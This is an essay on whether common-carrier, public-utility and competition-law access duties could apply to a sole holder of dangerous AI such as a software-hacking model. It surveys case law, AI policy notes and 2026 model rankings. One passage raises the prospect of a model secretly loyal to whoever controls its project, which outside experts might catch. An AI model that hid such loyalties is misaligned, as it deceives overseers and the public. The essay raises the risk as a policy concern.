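# Common-Carrier and Public-Utility Access Duties for a Sole Holder of Dangerous AI

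## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Many legal systems place special duties on businesses that the public cannot easily do without. A common carrier, such as a railway or a ferry, must serve anyone who pays a reasonable price. A public utility, such as an electricity company, has a similar duty to its customers, and a public body supervises its prices. Some writers now want the same treatment for artificial intelligence (AI). Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, finds the idea in outlets as different as *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, and Reuters.

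The hardest case for the idea is a sole holder, meaning one company, government or international body that is the only one to have, or to be allowed to have, an AI capability that could cause mass harm if anyone could use it. The usual example is finding and exploiting flaws in software. Access duties would require the holder to serve everyone who meets published conditions, on equal terms and at prices that an outside body can review. The hope is that states, firms and researchers barred from building the capability themselves would tolerate the ban in return for a right to use what the holder has built.

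### The case for one holder

If five laboratories each have a model that can break into most of the world's software, a thief can pick the worst guarded laboratory and copy its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Each laboratory's experiments can also go wrong, and competition with the other four gives each a reason to release early and skimp on testing. With one holder, a thief faces a single set of far better funded defences, fewer experiments can go wrong, and the holder can stop work for a few months without anyone overtaking it.

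Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues for at least a short monopoly on AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that does essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can). Its main reason is that a sole developer could slow down at the dangerous moments. The developer could also push ahead with the safer uses and ban some of the others outright. The argument is strongest where attack is easier than defence, because one leak is then enough to do the damage, however careful the other laboratories are.

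These claims are unsettled even within Forethought, whose earlier note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts most of them. It argues that regulation could restrain a race between several Western projects, and that rivals do some good by finding flaws in each other's systems and competing to look responsible. A single project would be a more valuable target, so it might draw heavier and earlier attacks. It might also provoke China into speeding up. The note tentatively concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance, mainly because it concentrates power. But it accepts part of the theft argument, since one well-defended project would probably keep the weights from most thieves, though perhaps not from a determined China.

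No sole holder exists in December 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computers can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of such open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

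These measures track general ability, and a company could be the only one with a particular dangerous skill for longer than they suggest. It could also have a stronger model that it has not released. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the likely pattern as a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another leads for a few months. A lasting sole holder would need something more, such as governments forbidding everyone else to train such models, or a lead so large that nobody could copy its work.

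### What the excluded parties stand to lose

States worry about depending on others for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, so most governments will be customers. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) argues that much of the world now gets frontier AI at the whim of the US government. In June 2026 that government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its strongest models, though it later relented. A fair price would not have helped the customers who lost service that month. Staying out of the market doesn't protect a state either, because attackers can use AI against its hospitals and banks whether or not it has AI of its own. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the leaps in AI models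 have made middle powers anxious about such attacks.

Firms have a more commercial complaint, which is that their supplier is often also a competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In the spring of 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for $3 billion. Anthropic, which also sold a coding assistant, then gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it was withdrawing direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson spoke of saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and two days after the notice the company's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf could still offer its users other companies' models, but under a sole holder it would have had no other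 supplier.

A supplier can handicap a competitor without cutting off its access. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, point to slower responses, lower volume limits and higher error rates, all of which can be imposed while the listed price stays the same. A customer would struggle to prove any of these from outside the supplier.

Researchers could lose the means to check the holder's work. Forethought's 2024 note observes that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. Its most alarming example is a model secretly loyal to whoever controls the project, which independent experts would be most likely to catch. Security researchers also want the capability because they need to know what an attacker could do. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM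 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases. Anyone deciding how quickly to release a fix would want to run that test before criminals do.

### Carrier, utility and essential facility

The law offers several models for a duty to serve, which people often confuse. In the Arkansas case *Jones v. Ferguson*, the court distinguished private carriers, who need not carry for anyone without a special agreement, from common carriers, who must take the usual goods from anyone who offers reasonable payment. A business becomes a common carrier by "holding out", or offering its service to the public at large. Cherry (2015) stresses that this status does not depend on market power, a point people often miss because they confuse carriers with utilities. A ferry that offers its service to the public at large is a common carrier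 even if it has nine competitors.

A public utility provides something that many other activities rely on, usually where competition works badly, and a public body supervises its prices, service and treatment of customers. Sitaraman says lawmakers have always identified these businesses by family resemblance, and the list has at times included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Ray, in *Off the Rails* (2024), traces the utility's duties to a bargain in which the state grants a legal monopoly or the use of public land and the company, in exchange, must serve all comers.

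In competition law, an essential facility is an input that a monopolist controls and that its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. The standard American example is AT&T's local telephone network, which the long-distance company MCI had to connect to in order to reach its customers. The essential facilities doctrine has weak standing in the United States. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, notes that the Supreme Court has discussed it by name only once, and refused to recognise it.

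A carrier's duty rests on an offer to the public, a utility's duty rests on public supervision of an essential service, and the duty to share an essential facility rests on harm to competition. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous model to itself has offered nothing to the public, so it owes the public nothing under the "holding out" test. Competition law might help a competitor such as Windsurf, but it does little for a health ministry or a university. Ray's bargain fits best, at least where a government has created the monopoly by forbidding everyone else to build, because the exclusive right is a favour that calls for something in return. Even then, a legislature would be wise to write the duty out in full. *Uncommon Carriage*, a study of American telecommunications law since the Civil War, finds that ideas of common carriage have varied so much that the field's coherence is doubtful.

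### What "access" can mean

A right of access could range from very limited to nearly complete. In the most limited form, the holder answers individual requests. For example, a hospital could send in the code of its booking system, and the holder would run the model on it and return a list of flaws. The hospital would never use the model directly, and the holder could have someone read every request before deciding whether to answer.

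Hosted access goes further by letting the customer connect its own software to a model on the holder's computers through an API (application programming interface). The customer may send many thousands of requests a day, and can build a product or a national cyber-defence on the model without explaining each step. The holder can still log the traffic, slow it down or switch it off. Forethought suggested a more generous version in a 2024 note, in which many companies would fine-tune a single project's models (train them further for particular purposes) and compete to sell access. Buyers could then choose between sellers, though every seller would depend on the same project for its models.

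The last step is to give the customer a copy of the weights. The customer can then run the model on its own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the holder cannot take it back. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that a supplier of open weights should in theory be unable to discriminate between users, although licence terms can restore some of its ability to do so.

Each step gives users more independence by reducing the holder's control, because a user is independent to the extent that the holder can neither watch the work nor stop it. Anyone who receives the weights becomes a second holder, so an arrangement meant to keep a sole holder can go no further than hosted access. A firm that wants equal treatment can get most of what it wants from a hosted service with enforceable rules, but a state that fears dependence would still have only the holder's promise about how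 it will use its power to cut off access. Forethought accepts this limit in its 2026 design, which borrows from the satellite consortium Intelsat and would give cheap but restricted API access to countries that join neither the project nor the race.

Hosted access also protects a model less well than it appears to. A customer can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them, a technique known as distillation. Winter-Levy and co-authors treat the ability to block distillation as one of the conditions for a lasting American lead. The more access a holder provides, the more answers others can collect to copy its model.

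### Serving everyone and refusing some

A duty to serve all comers has never covered everyone. The US Supreme Court said in *Terminal Taxicab Co. v. Kutz* (1916) that "the public does not mean everybody all the time." According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Common carriers*, the Court's decision in *Parrot v. Wells Fargo* (1872) allowed an exception for dangerous cargo. A railway that refuses explosives can still carry coal, mail and passengers, so the exception affects only a small part of its business. For a dangerous AI capability, the same exception would cover the whole service, because the dangerous capability is what customers are requesting. The Firefox test involves the same work whether the person ordering it wants to speed up a repair or break into a bank, and the request may be worded the same way in both cases.

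The holder therefore has to judge the customer as well as the request. It needs an admission test with published conditions on who the user is, what they want the capability for and how well they can guard it. A loose test lets customers cause the harm that justified having one holder, while a strict test means the duty to serve protects only a few large institutions that are on good terms with the holder and would probably have got access anyway.

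Someone must also apply the test, and a holder that competes with its applicants has reasons to fail them. Outsiders could at least dispute Anthropic's two explanations to Windsurf, first capacity and then the link with OpenAI. A claim that a capability is too dangerous to share is much harder to dispute, because a court or regulator must understand what the capability can do to judge whether the danger is real, and the holder has most of that knowledge.

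Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their rule with ordinary commercial models in mind. It makes exceptions for unlawful activity, for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and for the AI efforts of adversarial nations. These exceptions would be marginal for a coding assistant, but for a tool that breaks into computers they could cover most of the disputed applications. The exception for adversarial nations would also shut out the states most able to build a rival. Forethought's 2026 note calls for outsiders to benefit from the monopoly so that countries capable of stealing the weights, or of racing ahead with less care, have a reason not to, but a security-minded admission test would turn those countries away first.

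## What the law requires of common carriers and utilities

A legislature defining a sole holder's duties would have many precedents in the law of common carriers and utilities. Over several centuries, English and American law has required these businesses to serve on request, avoid undue discrimination between customers, exercise care, publish their terms and, more recently, obtain permission before ending service. A business can owe some of these duties but not others.

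### Where the duties came from

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. The customer had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force, so under the rules of the day the royal courts offered no remedy. The King's Bench held the ferryman liable anyway. Ray treats the case as a turning point toward a general duty of care for anyone in a "common calling", a trade that served the public, such as a smith's or a tailor's. Courts later dropped the special treatment of most trades but kept a stricter duty for carriers and innkeepers, who had to compensate customers for losses even when they had not been negligent. One reason was that an innkeeper had unusual opportunities to rob a guest without getting caught. A hospital that sends its booking system to a sole holder runs a similar risk, because the holder would then have a list of ways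 into the hospital's computers. But this duty protects only customers, so it would not help a bank that another customer used the model to attack.

The duty to serve also began with people who had no alternative. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), which Ray also discusses, an innkeeper turned away a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The judge ruled that the late hour was no excuse, since a traveller needs an inn most at night. In 1694, an English court had already held a carrier liable for refusing goods.

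Nachbar notes in *The Public Network* that regulated utilities often have to expand as demand grows, while most common carriers do not. This difference matters for AI because computing capacity is often short. A holder with only a carrier's duty could cite a shortage of capacity, as Anthropic's spokesperson did over Windsurf, and that defense would succeed if the shortage were real, whereas a holder with a utility's duty would have to add computers.

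The rule that prices must be reasonable has more to do with monopoly. Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice, wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would agree to pay, but that the owner of the only wharf in a port, or the only licensed one, had to keep charges moderate. In *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), judges applied this principle to the London Dock Company. Parliament had allowed importers to store wine before paying duty on it, and in London only the company's warehouses qualified. Lord Ellenborough held that a company taking the benefit of such a monopoly "must, as an equivalent, perform the duty attached to it on reasonable terms". This is the closest of the old cases to that of a sole holder protected by a law against building rival models, because the state had closed off the alternatives here too.

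The U.S. Supreme Court quoted both texts at length in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which handled grain travelling from seven or eight western states to the Atlantic coast. Nine firms controlled all fourteen warehouses and agreed on their prices every year. The Court upheld the cap even though these firms, unlike the London company, had no legal monopoly. It reasoned that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as the use continues. The Court gave no weight to three objections that an AI company would probably raise too: the business was new, no earlier statute resembled this one, and the owners had built their warehouses before it passed.

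Justice Stephen Field complained in his dissent, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*, that the public had no greater interest in grain stores than in family homes. He had a point, since it is hard to name a large business in which the public has no interest. The Court spent decades trying to separate businesses that involved a public interest from those that did not, and gave up in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices. *Historical Distortion* (Cherry, 2015) explains that the *Nebbia* Court also corrected a common misreading of *Munn*. The earlier judges had called the warehouses a "virtual monopoly", but they meant only that the buildings were well placed and that customers found it inconvenient to go elsewhere. Since *Nebbia*, a legislature has not had to prove that a business is a monopoly in order to regulate its prices.

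### Equal treatment, published terms and permission to leave

The duty to treat customers equally came late. The common law required "little more", in the words of an 1892 Supreme Court decision that Nachbar quotes, than that carriers take everyone's goods in order of arrival at reasonable charges. Legislatures went further. The legal scholar Blake Reid describes in *Uncommon Carriage* an 1848 New York law that required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they received them, but let newspapers arrange to have theirs sent sooner. A law for AI might make the same exception for a hospital under attack.

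Congress wrote the general rule into law for railways in the *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Section 2 forbade charging one customer more than another for "a like and contemporaneous service" in substantially similar circumstances, and section 3 forbade any undue preference. The Act also required railways to print their rates and keep them open to inspection. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced it, became the model for many later regulators, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, sets much the same rules for wholesale electricity. Rates must be just and reasonable, and utilities may not give undue preferences or maintain unreasonable differences in price or service. They must also file their terms with a federal regulator and give notice of changes.

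Without published terms, a rejected applicant cannot show that the holder broke its own rules. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, cites a Supreme Court opinion that calls the filing of rates "the heart of the common-carrier section" of the Communications Act, the main US law on telephone networks. Yoo also warns that posted prices help carriers collude, which a sole holder cannot do because it has no competitors. However, impostors could learn from a detailed published admission test which documents to forge. The holder could publish the conditions for admission and show only the regulator how it checks them.

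Under *Munn*, owners could escape control by closing the business. Modern statutes can limit this option. Reid explains that under section 214(a) of the Communications Act, a carrier may need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it withdraws a service. A similar rule would have required Anthropic to apply to a regulator before it gave Windsurf its five days' notice. For AI, the rule would have to specify whether replacing a model counts as ending a service, since companies regularly retire old models. It would also have to let the holder cut off a stolen account within minutes and explain why afterwards.

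### How a regulator decides a complaint

Laws against discrimination forbid only differences that are undue or unreasonable. Reid writes that in American telecommunications, a complaint depends on whether two customers receive a like service, whether the terms differ, and whether the company can justify the difference. Services are alike if customers see them as performing the same function.

Suppose a statute gives every bank that meets published security conditions a right to hosted access, to look for flaws in its own software. The sole holder admits a bank in Ohio and refuses one in Brazil that passed the same inspection. The Brazilian bank must first show that the statute covers it. Carriage law can reach across borders. Milestone Documents' *Interstate Commerce Act* notes that the 1887 Act covered transport to and from foreign countries. The AI statute would likewise have to state that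 it covers foreign customers.

The two banks want the same model for the same job, so the services look alike. The holder might reply that it sells the Ohio bank a supervised service, with inspectors who can visit at a day's notice, and that it has no such service to sell in Brazil. Courts sometimes accept that a special package is a different product. In a 1993 case that Yoo describes, a federal appeals court allowed cheaper bundles for telephone customers who wanted control over the path of their calls for reasons such as security. A regulator would have to examine closely whether the supervision changes what the bank receives. The terms plainly differ, because only the Ohio bank gets access.

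The remaining question is whether the holder can justify refusing the Brazilian bank. It can't cite poor security, since the banks passed the same inspection, and a shortage of computers would explain a delay better than a refusal. Its best argument is that it could not easily sue or prosecute a bank employee in Brazil who used the model to attack somebody else's systems. The banks do differ in this respect, but conditions on access could address much of the difference. The Brazilian bank could post a large deposit, accept live monitoring, or work through an American subsidiary that US courts can reach. A regulator that follows the ordinary approach should therefore order the holder to admit the bank on such conditions.

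The holder might instead say that it distrusts a particular customer. Telephone companies faced the same problem with illegal bookmakers, and Reid collects the cases. In 1949 a federal court reasoned that a company could reasonably refuse a criminal use of the line, but not a person of bad character. Courts disagreed about how much proof a company needed. An Ohio court criticised a company in 1946 for withholding a telephone on a police chief's suspicion, while a Pennsylvania court accepted a company's own reasonable certainty in 1962. *Pike v. Southern Bell* (1955) shows the danger of a low standard. The company refused May Pike a telephone on the pretext that a Louis Pike ran a bar for black customers, and it lost. Someone with a hacking model can do far more harm than a bookmaker with a telephone, so a legislature would probably let the AI holder act on weaker evidence, but that would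 also make pretexts harder to expose.

If the US government forbids sales to foreign banks, the Brazilian bank's complaint fails at once. Federal law already required telephone companies to cut off gamblers when a law enforcement agency gave notice, and no duty to serve overrode that requirement. A carrier's duty would protect the bank from the holder's own prejudice or commercial interest, but it would not have helped anyone who lost access under the government's June 2026 order.

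### What makes a business a carrier

Courts apply these duties only to businesses that count as common carriers or utilities, and lawyers disagree about what makes a business count. Some say the test is monopoly. Yoo objects that taxis, inns and trucks have owed carriers' duties despite having plenty of competitors. Reid adds that nobody treats the few big sellers of spectacles or office supplies as carriers. Cherry considers the monopoly theory a historical error that matters because telephone and broadband companies use it to argue that their duties should end once they face competition. The same argument would help an AI company. If one provider after another leads for a few months, a duty that depends on monopoly would end each time a rival caught up, perhaps before a regulator had heard a complaint.

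On another view, any business that holds itself out as serving the public is a common carrier. Reid thinks this is circular, because a company that discriminates is not serving everyone, so it is not a carrier and has no duty to stop discriminating. When the FCC's rules for internet providers seemed to work this way, Judge Brett Kavanaugh said they amounted to a "simple prohibition against false advertising". The circularity is especially awkward for dangerous AI, whose holder may need to vet every applicant individually. Under a 1976 appeals court ruling that Yoo quotes, a business that decides case by case whether to deal with someone is not a common carrier, so the more carefully the holder vets applicants, the weaker the claim that it is one. Admitting everyone who meets fixed conditions would strengthen the claim, but the holder would lose some discretion over unusual applicants.

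American legislatures have mostly settled which businesses are common carriers by naming industries. Congress covered railways in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. This avoids the theoretical dispute but can leave an industry's status unstable. The FCC, for example, classed broadband providers as carriers in 2015 and reversed itself in 2017. The current Communications Act would not make hosted AI a carrier. It reserves that status for services that transmit a user's information "without change in the form or content". Services that generate or transform information fall into a separate class, which the FCC may not treat as carriers. Since generating and transforming information is most of what a model does, making a sole holder a carrier would require a separate statute.

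Reid concludes that common carriage is not a coherent body of law. The rules vary as much as the kinds of businesses that count as carriers. One appeals court held in 1940 that a telegraph company had to carry defamatory messages, while other courts held companies liable for knowingly carrying them. On this view, calling a business a carrier shows little more than an intention to regulate it.

Ray answers that the law makes sense once we separate two groups that courts confused. The first is innkeepers and businesses that offer to carry people or goods, and the second is utilities and other businesses whose duties come from a bargain with the state. In Ray's account, the confusion began with railways, which belonged to both groups, and telegraphs, which seemed to. *Munn* then made it much worse by extending utilities' duties to anything of public interest. Nachbar, too, finds the justifications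 for equal access surprisingly consistent over time, and thinks they have depended on whether people regarded an industry as public rather than on its economics.

Reid is more persuasive about labels, since Ray's tidy history depends on undoing a precedent that is almost 150 years old. But the dispute matters less for a sole holder than for the social media companies that prompted most of it. A holder protected by a government ban on rivals has struck the kind of bargain Ray describes, while a company that is alone only because its model is better has not, and Ray would not treat its market power as a reason to impose the duties. Cherry notes that a legislature may still impose them by statute, even on a business that never owed them at common law. Reid's objection to arguing from the label would not apply to a statute that spells out its own rules.

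### A product that differs with every request

Yoo's doubts are more practical. Yoo thinks carriage rules work best when the product is a commodity, its connections with other products are simple, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is complete and each firm's demand is steady. Water, gas and electricity are the successful cases. One kilowatt-hour is much like another, so a regulator can concentrate on the price. When quality varies, a company can obey a price cap but lower the quality. Studies of American cable television found that price regulation lowered the listed price but raised the price adjusted for the number and quality of channels.

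Equal treatment is also harder to check when the quality of service varies. Suppose the Brazilian bank wins its case, and the model then finds three flaws in its software and thirty in the Ohio bank's. No one could tell from the two lists of flaws alone whether the Brazilian bank's software is better, the model found more flaws in Ohio by chance because it can give different answers to the same request, or the holder is giving its foreign customer less computing time.

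A regulator could instead check the inputs to the work: the model version, computing time, place in the queue and safety filters. It could also run a blind test. Suppose it plants 100 known flaws in a sample program and submits the program through both accounts. The Ohio account finds 80 flaws and the Brazilian one finds 60. If each flaw is an independent trial, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 tests. The regulator would have to disguise the program so the holder did not recognise it, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. This is feasible, but it takes more technical skill than checking a railway's price list.

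The holder may also have good safety reasons to put tighter filters on a riskier customer, and it can then argue that the two customers are buying different products. Equal prices would not prove equal treatment either. As Yoo points out, a company can charge its own subsidiary and an outside competitor the same ruinous price, because the parent gains whatever the subsidiary loses. Yoo's commodity condition is therefore a serious objection to promising customers an equally good service, at least without price review and regular testing. It is a weaker objection to the duty to admit them, since a regulator does not need to compare answers to see whether the holder let the Brazilian bank in.

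### Constitutional objections in the United States

A holder could argue that forced service takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The warehouse owners in *Munn* made a related argument under the Fourteenth Amendment and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that result in *Budd v. New York* (1892), where the state had capped the charge for handling grain at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. The objection to hosted access is weak as long as prices cover the holder's costs and a fair return, since customers receive answers and the holder keeps the model. It would be stronger against a law that made the holder run a service at a loss and forbade it to close, because the judges in *Munn* had relied on the owners' freedom to quit. It would be stronger still against an order to hand over the weights, which are a trade secret. The Supreme Court accepted in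 *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, though the government could usually still enforce such an order if it paid compensation.

The other objection is that the First Amendment protects a business from having to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that companies that select and arrange other people's speech have some protection against having to carry messages they would rather leave out. Ray notes that the majority did not discuss common carriers, whose legal position remains unclear. He argues that a legislature cannot remove a constitutional right by redefining "common carrier."

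For vulnerability testing, this objection also looks weak. The holder privately sends the software's owner a list of flaws, which few people would read as a statement of the holder's opinions. The holder would have a better case if the law made its model write political speeches. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its equal-service law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because it regarded the custom designs as her own speech. A model that composes a new answer to every request is more like a designer than a telephone line, though it can be disputed whether its output is the company's speech at all. A statute that covered only technical work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, would avoid most of the risk.

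## When competition law forces a monopolist to share

Until a legislature passes such a statute, an excluded firm would have to rely on general competition law. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by anticompetitive conduct, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abuse of a dominant position. Neither law forbids having a monopoly, but American and European courts have sometimes made a monopolist share something its competitors could not do without.

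### From railway bridges to a four-part test

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) traces the American doctrine to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railway companies had taken over two bridges and a ferry company, and with them every rail crossing of the Mississippi at St. Louis. The government asked the Supreme Court to break up the group. The Court instead ordered the group to negotiate fair terms of access for competitors or be broken up. A sole holder of dangerous AI presents a similar choice between access and break-up. Breaking it up would produce several holders, so access is the remedy that keeps the supposed benefits of having one.

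The monopolist Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns tried to set up their own electricity services, it refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power over its lines, though it had no engineering reason to refuse. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the company had broken the Sherman Act. The towns were public bodies, but the law helped them because they wanted to compete with Otter Tail in selling electricity.

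A federal appeals court first relied on the essential facilities doctrine by name in *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), a dispute over a lease that kept other professional football teams out of Washington's stadium. The court said an owner need not share if sharing would stop it from serving its own customers adequately.

The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which MCI, a long-distance company, needed access to AT&T's local network. The claimant must show that a monopolist controls an essential facility, that a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied the competitor use of the facility, and that providing it is feasible. Guggenberger notes that the same appeals court later read the feasibility element to include every legitimate business reason for refusing.

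### The American retreat

Phillip Areeda, a leading antitrust scholar, in 1989 called the essential facilities doctrine "an epithet in need of limiting principles". *Terminal Railroad* concerned competitors who had combined to control a bottleneck, and Areeda thought later judges had stretched it to single companies without a consistent rationale. He wanted courts to order sharing only when it would substantially improve competition, and never when the owner had a legitimate business reason to refuse. He also thought no court should impose a duty it could not explain or adequately supervise.

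The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Congress had required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and regulators had already penalised it for serving competitors badly. A customer of one competitor then sued under the Sherman Act and lost. The Court reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment and help competitors collude, and that judges are ill suited to setting prices and terms. It neither adopted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but said that claims under it should fail where a public agency can already compel access. Abrams (2025) argues that courts cite *Trinko* in many cases where it does not apply, but thinks it should govern disputes where regulation already provides access rights, including rights to the long-term memory of AI agents. A statute that created a sole holder and let a regulator order access would therefore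 probably defeat a competition claim in America.

Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, finds that courts have substantially narrowed the duty to deal in recent decades. But Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, points to *Viamedia*, a 2020 appeals court decision that rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended duty-to-deal claims. The main surviving precedent is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and would not sell it tickets even at full price. Only a firm that had bought access before losing it, as Windsurf had, could base its claim on that case.

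Even an existing customer may lose a claim for access. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Friedland, 2026), the medical company AliveCor had built a feature that used the Apple Watch's heart-rate data to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Apple switched to an algorithm that was more accurate during exercise, stopped sharing the old algorithm's data, and released its own feature for detecting irregular rhythms. AliveCor's feature became unreliable, and the company withdrew it. AliveCor cited internal discussions in which Apple acknowledged that the change could harm competitors' features. The court still ruled for Apple, because AliveCor had not argued that *Aspen Skiing* applied and had not shown that the old data were an essential facility. A sole holder of dangerous AI could similarly make a customer's product unreliable by replacing one model with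 another.

*Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, argues that the *AliveCor* court was too generous in treating essential facilities as an exception at all. It quotes Judge Douglas Ginsburg and others, who argue that supporters of forced sharing often underestimate how well a determined competitor can work around a missing technology. That is a good reason for caution in an ordinary software market, but it does not apply where a competitor would commit an offence by training its own model.

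Guggenberger counts the common objections to the doctrine among its "persistent myths" and argues that critics exaggerate how hard access is to administer and ignore the alternatives. In *Terminal Railroad* the alternative was a break-up, which is also hard for a court to carry out. This argument is weaker for dangerous AI, because the St. Louis companies had to agree on terms for running trains over a bridge, while a judge supervising an AI company would also have to decide who could safely use the model.

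### The European line

European courts began from a stricter rule than *MCI* and have since loosened it. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters used copyright in their programme listings to stop a publisher from printing a single weekly guide to all the channels. The Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings because the refusal blocked a new product that viewers wanted. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court found no duty to share. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network, but it could also sell papers by post and in shops. The Court said the network would be indispensable only if even a newspaper with as many readers as the owner's could not viably run a second one.

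The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) keep two conditions that must be met before a company has to share an input it developed solely for its own use. The applicant must have no real or potential substitute, and refusing access must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the applicant. If the input is intellectual property, the refusal must generally also hold back technical development, for instance by preventing a new product. An applicant who only wants to copy the owner's existing service does not qualify.

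The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), usually called *Android Auto*, removed the need to prove indispensability in many other cases. Enel X managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric vehicles, and its JuicePass app let drivers find and reserve a charger. It wanted the app to work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto, since drivers were using the app more and more without it.

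The Court held that this did not matter. Google had built the platform so that other companies could use it, so a refusal can be abusive if access would merely make the app more attractive to consumers. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the competition scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo considers this a major change that would probably have altered the result in *Bronner*.

A sole holder's duty to share then depends heavily on whom it already serves. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous model to itself can require a company seeking access to prove that the model is indispensable. If the laboratory opens the model to fifty chosen companies, a fifty-first can argue that it has less to prove because the laboratory developed the model for others to use. This rule makes sense for a car's screen, but it gives a cautious laboratory a reason to refuse everyone access.

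### Security as a reason to refuse

*Android Auto* also lets a company refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. Otherwise the company must build the necessary connection within a reasonable time, though it may charge an appropriate fee. Arnold & Porter (2025), another law firm, recounts that Google first told Enel X that it supported only multimedia and messaging apps, then cited security and the cost of the work when Enel X asked again in December 2018. In October 2020 Google published a template for charging apps, which suggests that any security problem could be solved.

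This defence fits dangerous AI imperfectly. A customer who uses a hosted model to break into a bank does not damage the model or the holder's computers. The holder would have to argue instead that it was protecting the public. The European Commission accepts such arguments in principle and gives the example of a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers. But a company has to prove its case, and it loses if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. Live monitoring, for example, might make a refusal unnecessary.

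The public aim must also be "genuine and objectively defined", which it can be if it comes from legislation, official guidance or an impartial standard. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns said that competitors' nails were unsafe, and European courts have held since then that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market because it judges them dangerous. An AI company could answer that it is withholding its own product, not removing anyone else's, and no court has settled whether that distinction matters. Still, a holder that applied an admission test set by law would be in a much safer legal position than one that relied on its own opinion of the danger.

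When a monopolist has a legal duty to give access, under *Trinko* American courts should leave the matter to the regulator. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a breach of such a duty as a possible abuse in its own right, and the applicant need not prove indispensability. A firm in Lyon could therefore complain to both an AI regulator and a competition authority, while a firm in Chicago could probably complain only to the regulator.

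### Should general-purpose models be harder to reach?

Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* argued in 2024, before *Android Auto*, that European law was already too ready to force access. He expects other companies to build on general-purpose models as platforms, and accepts that the market may end up with only a few. But he thinks large technology companies compete hard to create new markets and need to keep much of the value when they succeed. Their failures, such as Windows Phone and Google Plus, show that market power doesn't guarantee a return. He also warns that access rules tend to last. After more than twenty years of liberalisation, rules meant to bring competition to European telecommunications were still expanding.

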